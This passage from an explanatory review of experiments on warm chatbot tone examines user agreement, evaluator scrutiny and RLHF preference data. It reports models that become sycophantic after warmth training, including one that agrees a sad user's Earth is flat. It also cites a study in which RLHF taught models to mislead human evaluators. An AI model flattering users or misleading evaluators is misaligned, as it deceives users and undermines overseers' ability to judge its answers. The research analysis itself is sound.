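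Participants were free to search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. This measures checking better than asking people afterwards whether they looked anything up.

Participants rated the warm chatbot's answers 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral chatbot's 4.8, so the comparison is between a very warm chatbot and a fairly warm one.

### Agreement and accuracy

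The researchers estimated how the warm tone changed the odds of each outcome, after allowing for differences between people and between questions. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The values in the table are converted from their published estimates. A value of 2 means the warm tone doubled the odds, and 1 means it made no difference.

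| Outcome | Effect of the warm tone on the odds | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the chatbot** | | | |
| When it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
| When it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| All answers | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 0.077 |
| **Answered correctly** | | | |
| When the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.35 |
| All answers | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 0.23 |
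| **Checked the answer** | | | |
| Opened an ordinary website | 0.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | 0.50 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 0.75 |
| Wrote to the chatbot | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 | 0.39 |

The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the increase when it was wrong, because only that result was significant, but the two p-values fall just on either side of 0.05. As in many of the mood experiments, this difference in significance does not show that the effects differ.

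The researchers did not test whether the effect of tone differed between right and wrong answers. A rough calculation from their published figures, treating the two estimates as independent, gives an effect on wrong answers 1.06 times the effect on right ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.7. The warm tone could therefore have made people considerably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or somewhat better.

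The paper gives no raw agreement rates for each tone, but its models imply roughly these for an otherwise typical person and question:

| | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Answer discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Warm chatbot | 85% | 53% | 32 points |

Discrimination falls by 8 points here even though the warm tone raised the odds of agreement by almost the same factor for right and wrong answers. Most people already agreed with the right answers, so doubling the odds could not add as many percentage points there. The percentages matter more for counting the errors people accept. But the drop is not good evidence that people examined the answers less, because it would also occur if they agreed more with everything.

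The same pattern would also occur if people examined a warm chatbot's answers less. Suppose the warm tone led a quarter of the people who would have disagreed to accept the answer without thinking. Agreement would rise from 75% to 81% for right answers and from 35% to 51% for wrong ones, which is close to the implied figures. When people accept answers by default, it is hard to tell greater trust from less scrutiny using agreement rates alone.

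The warm tone had no clear effect on accuracy, which was, if anything, slightly higher with the warm chatbot across all answers. Correct answers from agreeing with the chatbot when it was right offset errors from agreeing when it was wrong. Some of the people who made those errors would probably have made a different mistake with the neutral chatbot, since there were two other wrong options.

### Who looked things up

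Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the individual. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Only 13% neither wrote to the chatbot nor opened any other source during the task.

The warm tone had no detectable effect on any kind of checking, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether people check a warm chatbot's answers less. People who always check or never check provide little information about the effect of tone. The results are compatible with a warm chatbot cutting the odds that someone opens a website by 90%, or tripling them.

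Participants were also no more likely to look something up when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They apparently could not tell from the answers which ones needed checking, as one would expect if the wrong answers were as plausible as the right ones.

Opening more websites did not make people more accurate either. The extension recorded which pages they opened but not what they read. Someone can open a page and only glance at it, or think hard about an answer without opening anything, so page visits measure only part of what scrutiny means in the mood experiments. Thought listing would have helped measure the rest.

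Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict and people are unsure, a friendly tone nudges them towards the chatbot's answer without their noticing. The researchers did not test whether warmth mattered more to people who were unsure or had found conflicting sources. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided, and four counted it against the chatbot. This fits an unnoticed influence, but people would also rarely mention tone if it hardly affected them.

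### Identical arguments in a warm or neutral tone

In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) ran a larger experiment on advice about a decision with no right answer. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning to build a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

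Participants then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, the participants answered both questions again. The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. In the warm version, it added greetings, praise and emojis. In some conversations, it also related its points to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched to rejecting the budget, among those who first approved it |
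|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personal references | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personal references | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant's tone made no detectable difference to people's decisions. When the groups with and without personal references are combined, 57% of people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it, both with the warm assistant and with the neutral one. The margin of error on this comparison is about 11 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect remains possible.

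Warmth affected confidence in the experts, but not in the expected direction. Without personal references, the warm assistant lowered confidence 7.7 points less than the neutral one did, after adjusting for differences between participants (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). With personal references, it lowered confidence 4.0 points more, but this difference was not significant. The interaction was significant (p = 0.014), so the effect of a warm tone seems to depend on what else is in the message.

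The researchers suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise made people suspect it was trying to persuade them, but they tested neither idea. The warm answers were also easier to read, and warmth alone no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included readability. Because the warm wording made the answers easier to read, the analysis cannot separate the effects of warmth and readability.

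Everyone received the same arguments, with no weak version for comparison, so the experiment could detect an overall difference in persuasion but not a change in how closely people examined the arguments.

The first experiment suggests that a warm tone increases agreement and the second found no sign of this, but they do not clearly contradict each other because both results are compatible with a wide range of effects. The tasks also differed, and emojis that are normal in a cheerful reply to a trivia question may seem out of place in an argument about flood defences.

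### When the tone changes the advice

In *Personalized to Persuade*, the researchers wrote the arguments in advance. If a developer just tells a chatbot to be cheerful, the content of its answers may change along with the tone.

This happened in an experiment by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, which compared two AI advisers, one extroverted and agreeable, the other conscientious and more anxious. The 31 participants each played an investor described in a short story, discussed four shares with one adviser, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in them. They then did the same with the other adviser.

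An expert had also ranked the shares by how well they suited each investor. Participants' agreement with the expert, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.12 after talking to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after talking to the conscientious one. They were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.5 versus 4.9 out of 7, p = 0.005).

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the adviser that gave worse advice. But across all participants, there was no significant difference between the two advisers in trust in their competence or in emotional trust, meaning how content people felt relying on them. Emotional trust was higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (p = 0.034).

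The evidence that the advice led to worse decisions is also weak. The researchers report no test of the difference between the advisers, and rankings of only four shares vary widely by chance. If people ranked at random, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the observed difference of 0.14.

More importantly, the extroverted adviser emphasised the good points of investments and overlooked serious drawbacks. A participant who scrutinised every sentence could still have chosen badly because she hadn't been told the risks. The result is a reason to worry about cheerful advisers, but it isn't evidence that cheerfulness makes people less careful.

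Training a model to be warm can also change what it says. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warm were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. They separately varied whether it was complimentary or neutral and whether it adopted the participant's view or kept giving both sides. Participants who talked to the complimentary chatbot felt more strongly that they were dealing with a social being, and people who felt this also trusted the chatbot more.

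Too much friendliness may make people wary, though. People found a complimentary chatbot less authentic when it adopted their view than when it gave both sides, but they found a neutral chatbot more authentic when it adopted their view. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeable version to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

Sun and Wang did not vary the quality of the arguments. Their complimentary chatbot was friendly, but they also instructed it to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which express approval of the user's opinion. Participants noticed little difference between the chatbots, rating the complimentary one 5.0 out of 7 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.8.

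The effect of tone may also vary between users. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), an experiment on the tone of AI explanations, found that tone influenced older people's decisions more than younger people's. The effects also depended on whether the AI acted as an assistant, an expert or a source of second opinions.

### Four routes from tone to agreement

Neither experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne measured mood, nor did the experiment on financial advisers. Sun and Wang asked about irritation and anger, but combined the answers with reports of looking for flaws into one score. Tone had no significant effect on that score, but it is impossible to tell from the score whether feelings and scrutiny changed separately.

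If a warm tone does increase agreement, it could do so in at least four ways:

| Route | Right answers | Wrong answers | What else should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone improves people's mood, which makes them less careful | Little change or a small rise | A larger rise | Mood improves and people check less |
| The tone signals that all is well, without changing mood | Little change or a small rise | A larger rise | People check less, but their mood stays the same |
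| People like or trust the chatbot more | A rise | A rise | Ratings of liking or trust go up, and people may check less |
| People do not want to contradict a friendly partner | A small rise, since few people disagree | A larger rise, since more people disagree | The effect shrinks when the chatbot cannot see their choice |

The agreement rates in *The Decision to Verify* are too imprecise to distinguish between these possibilities, so any conclusion has to rest mostly on other measures.

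There is some evidence that a warm chatbot improves people's mood, which is the first step of the mood route. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of conversations, and a more positive chatbot was associated with greater happiness afterwards, independently of how positive the user had been. But a whole conversation may improve someone's mood more than a brief compliment, such as "Amazing question!", before a factual answer. A better mood could also act as a cue to agree instead of reducing scrutiny, in which case people would agree more with both right and wrong answers.

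Soldat proposed the second route for coloured paper and smiling faces. To test it with a chatbot, researchers would have to measure trust as well as mood and checking, because people who trust a chatbot more have less reason to check its answers.

*The Decision to Verify* found that people who generally trusted chatbots agreed more with both right and wrong answers, and were much less likely to check them by opening ordinary websites. This trust was a difference between people, measured after the task, so the finding does not establish that a warm tone has the same effect. In the flood experiment, the warm tone changed neither emotional trust nor trust in the assistant's honesty and lack of bias.

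One possible reason is that the neutral assistant already seemed friendly. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), warmth increased trust, closeness and perceived usefulness, but mostly when it rose from low to medium or high. Participants in both experiments by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne rated even the neutral chatbots above the midpoint for warmth. A comparison with a curt chatbot might show a larger effect on trust, but it would be less informative about the effect of the extra praise and emojis that developers can add to an already polite assistant.

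Of the ways a warm tone might increase agreement, reluctance to contradict a friendly partner is the least tested. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants chose their answers on a survey page and didn't have to tell the chatbot they disagreed, which should have made it easier to reject its answer. Researchers could test the effect of this reluctance by having some people answer in the chat and others answer privately. If a warm tone increased agreement only in the chat, people would probably be agreeing out of politeness, and might have examined the chatbot's answer as carefully as anyone else.

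## Warm tone in human ratings and in model training

A wrong answer from a warm chatbot can have wider effects if an evaluator accepts it than if a user does, because developers may then train a model on the evaluator's mistake.

As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, explain, developers use evaluators' choices between answers to the same question to train a preference model, a second AI system that scores answers. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores, or rewards. The usual formula is:

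Chance of choosing answer A over answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1.5 gives the higher-scoring answer an 82% chance. Anything that regularly sways evaluators therefore affects the reward, whether or not it makes an answer better.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a small bias could survive this process. Suppose a fifth of the choices come from evaluators whose state of mind makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall chance of choosing that kind by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and raises its reward by about 0.12. Collecting more choices does not remove the bias, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions.

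Training can magnify a small bias in evaluators' ratings. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small reward matters. With an invented penalty strength of 0.1, an extra reward of 0.12 would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Nobody has measured such a bias in evaluators, so this example only illustrates that a small one could matter.

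### Four premises and a missing step

The worry about warm answers has four premises:

1. Warm answers improve evaluators' mood, or signal that all is well.
2. Evaluators work in conditions where this affects how carefully they judge.
3. They become worse at telling good answers from bad ones.
4. Their choices therefore favour warm, weak answers.

The last premise does not follow from the others. Evaluators who cannot tell good answers from bad ones will choose more or less at random. A model trained on their choices learns less about accuracy, but the choices do not favour errors. Evaluators will favour warm, weak answers only if they also like warmth for its own sake. This preference is a level effect, and it can distort training even when evaluators read carefully.

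The next table uses invented numbers to separate the two problems. A right answer normally leads a wrong one by 1.5. The level effect adds 0.5 to the score of every warm answer, while lower scrutiny halves the right answer's lead whenever either answer is warm.

| Chance of choosing the right answer when... | Level effect only | Lower scrutiny only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| both answers are neutral | 82% | 82% | 82% |
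| both answers are warm | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| only the right answer is warm | 88% | 68% | 78% |
| only the wrong answer is warm | 73% | 68% | 56% |

Comparing pairs of warm answers with pairs of neutral answers would separate the bonus evaluators give for warmth from the effect of lower scrutiny. When both answers are warm, the bonuses cancel out, so any drop in correct choices must come from lower scrutiny. Researchers would have to show each evaluator only one kind of pair per session, because a good mood from warm answers could carry over to later choices between neutral ones.

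### Do warm answers cheer evaluators up?

The evidence on mood comes from users. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, people felt happier after discussing nine of twelve topics with a chatbot than after writing journal entries about them, and the benefit was larger for unpleasant topics. The study did not compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the social psychologist Anat Perry says that chatbots' flattering comments make us "feel good", which is a plausible expert impression but not a measurement.

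Evaluators may enjoy praise such as "Amazing question!" less than users do, because they often did not write the question. How much this matters depends on how developers collect the evaluators' choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions, so praise is more likely to please them.

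Warm wording could still signal that all is well without improving anyone's mood. But an evaluator who reads dozens of answers that begin with a compliment may soon stop treating compliments as a sign of anything.

### Evaluators have instructions to judge quality

The most doubtful premise is that evaluators work in conditions where mood affects their judgment. Developers ask them to judge quality, and in the student-fee experiments, happy students given a similar instruction were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones. Happy students also rated the quality of the arguments as accurately as unhappy students did. Most research on mood has studied people who could form an opinion without thinking about quality.

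One reply is that evaluators are often in a hurry. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a report about a worker whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words, sometimes more. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that people who rated answers from Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes.

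Most adults can read 500 words in two or three minutes, so fifteen minutes is enough to read an answer of that length several times, though perhaps not to check every claim. Three minutes is closer to the conditions in Mackie and Worth's experiments, where happy readers who could read a message only once responded similarly to strong and weak arguments.

Evaluators in a hurry also miss errors in neutral answers, so time pressure supports the worry only if it makes them miss more errors in warm ones. Mackie and Worth's results suggest that it might, since readers in a neutral mood coped with the same time limit, but none of their readers had been asked to rate the arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators with three to ten minutes per answer accepted more wrong answers after a model had trained on approximations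 of human judgments, but the study did not vary tone.

Another reply is that evaluators work long shifts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared pairs of answers for about five hours a day. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists mood and fatigue among the factors that can affect how likely data labelers are to make mistakes.

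Five hours of comparing answers is more likely to leave someone tired or bored than cheerful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about distress, and suggest that evaluators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional support. If so, a bad mood could also favour warm answers, by making warmth more attractive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers.

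A stronger reply is that instructions to judge quality do not always work. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels showing who had written a comment biased people's judgments of its logic more than they biased language models' judgments. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to favor dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant. A warm tone might be a similar cue. That would be a reason to distrust the ratings, but it would not show that mood had made the evaluators careless.

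### Warm style and flattering content

The best evidence on whether a warm tone makes people worse judges of quality comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one of its three experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum, in the position of someone the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

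Participants rated the endorsing replies 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97). The style of the reply did not significantly affect these ratings or the preference for endorsement. If the forum's view was the better advice, participants preferred the worse advice to about the same extent in either style. The experiment therefore found no sign that a warm style raised ratings overall or made participants distinguish less between better and worse advice.

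This does not rule out a modest effect, since the width of the published intervals suggests the experiment could have missed a change of about half a point in the preference for endorsement. The participants were also judging advice about their own supposed behaviour, and nobody had told them to look for errors. An evaluator with no stake in the dispute might find endorsement less appealing.

People also preferred endorsement in the other experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model, and those whose model took their side rated its responses 0.46 points higher. Across all three experiments, people rated flattering advice about 9 to 15% higher for quality. It also made them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Developers who train on such ratings would reward advice that makes disputes harder to settle.

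### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one assistant. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth with its default behaviour. They then tested how each version responded when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer:

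| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only figures in the same column can be meaningfully compared. All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how easily the user could persuade them to abandon a correct answer.

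Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first assistant 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Ratings of the default assistant did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones.

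These people did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, because they never saw the accuracy test and the policy questions had no agreed answers. For the same reason, their ratings provide no evidence about scrutiny. The ratings do show that people can rate an assistant lower for a manner that makes it more reliable on other questions. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it.

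In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the assistants. An AI grader scored the final emails about equally in all four groups. Adjusted for first-draft quality, the accuracy-first group's scores were 0.03 points higher than the default group's on a 0-to-5 scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). More candid feedback therefore had no clear benefit on this fairly easy task.

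### What evaluators' choices already favour

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for biases in evaluators' choices that developers had already collected. They used a language model to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from one such dataset, HH-RLHF, on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. Agreement was among the best predictors of which answer evaluators preferred, and evaluators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

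In a separate test with 266 common misconceptions, paid workers chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong, without being able to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Their mistakes seem to come more from missing knowledge than from carelessness.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined three datasets, including Community Alignment, which contains choices from people in five countries. Their measure is the percentage of pairs in which evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

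| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, evaluators only slightly preferred agreement, and often where the user was right. The figure for Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers to their own questions, is more worrying, at 23.4. The contrast with the other datasets fits the idea that people are more easily flattered about themselves, though the datasets differ in other ways.

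None of this directly concerns warmth, since an assistant can agree curtly or correct someone kindly. Sharma and colleagues included friendliness and empathy among their features, but a link between friendliness and preference would only suggest that friendliness raises ratings overall. To detect lower scrutiny, they would have had to check whether truthfulness mattered less to raters when the answers were friendly.

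Developers can also reward agreement without involving evaluators' moods. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge in place of people. They wrote the judge's instructions around values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose because these seemed likely to encourage agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that de-emphasized those values.

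### Warmth and errors arriving together

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmth and accuracy may not be separate features of an answer, although the argument so far has treated them as separate. An earlier version of their paper appeared in 2025, so the two versions are not independent evidence.

They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had a language model rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They summarise the increase in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages across models and tests are towards the bottom of that range or below it:

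| Question | Average increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Training on any new set of responses might have made the models worse, so the researchers also trained three of them on cold versions of the same conversations. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. Shorter answers explained little of the increase in errors.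 Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

No evaluators took part in the training, so warmth can come with errors even when nobody's scrutiny falls. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may often sacrifice honesty for kindness when they write, or that evaluators may have taught earlier models to do so by rewarding warmth over correctness. They tested neither idea.

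This makes a level effect more harmful than it first appears. Suppose a neutral model gets 20% of plain questions wrong and its warm version gets 27.4% wrong. If evaluators cannot spot the errors and choose the warm answer 60% of the time, 24.4% of the answers they prefer will be wrong, only slightly more than the 23.7% expected if they chose at random. But if developers train the model on these preferences until all its answers are warm, the error rate could rise by the full 7.4 points.

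It also complicates research on scrutiny. If evaluators approve more errors from a warm model than from a neutral one, that may be because the warm model makes more of them. Comparing the share of each model's errors that evaluators approve could also mislead, because the two models may make different kinds of mistakes. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers must give evaluators the same right and wrong answers in both styles, as Yazan and colleagues did with users.

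These results give evaluators a reason to check warm answers more closely than neutral ones, at least when the user has sounded sad or mistaken. A warm tone may instead lead people to check less closely.

### Safeguards

Each explanation of the mood effect implies a different remedy. None of the studies described here tested these remedies by comparing how well evaluators judged warm and neutral answers.

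| Safeguard | Explanation that implies it | Use with evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to attend to accuracy | Safe-environment, mood-maintenance | Common in some form, but untested against warm tone |
| More time | Capacity | Recommended, but untested against warm tone |
| Reminders about tone | Safe-environment | Apparently untried |
| Neutral rewrites before rating | All three | Apparently untried |

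Developers could give evaluators more specific instructions, such as to list factual errors before choosing an answer. The closest test used a preference model instead of people. Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversations the model was scoring, and the answers it picked were less sycophantic. People may not respond the same way.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends realistic time limits, checks on unusually fast work and pay that does not penalise careful work. These measures should also help evaluators judge neutral answers, so they are worthwhile even if warmth has no effect on scrutiny. But more time will not help much if evaluators see no reason to use it.

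Researchers could remind raters that friendly wording is not evidence of accuracy. In the weather survey, mentioning the weather was enough to make students on sunny days respond to argument strength. Cheng and colleagues found a less encouraging result when they told 801 people that a reply came from either a person or an AI system. People rated the same replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but flattering replies swayed their judgment of a dispute just as much. Similarly, a reminder about tone might lower the ratings of all warm answers without making anyone check them more carefully.

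The most thorough remedy is to rewrite every answer in a neutral tone before evaluators see it. This should work whichever explanation is right, and it would also remove a level effect. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a language model can do this on a large scale, although they used their cold rewrites for training, not rating. Rewriting could introduce or hide errors, so developers would have to check that the content stayed the same. They would also need separate ratings of tone, since users may reasonably want a friendly assistant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar separation, using style-specific labels, to address the tendency to prefer longer answers.

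Neutral wording would not remove flattery from the content. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred replies that took their side even when the style was machine-like. To address this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking which kinds of claim make evaluators favour agreement, then adjusting the weight of those choices before training.
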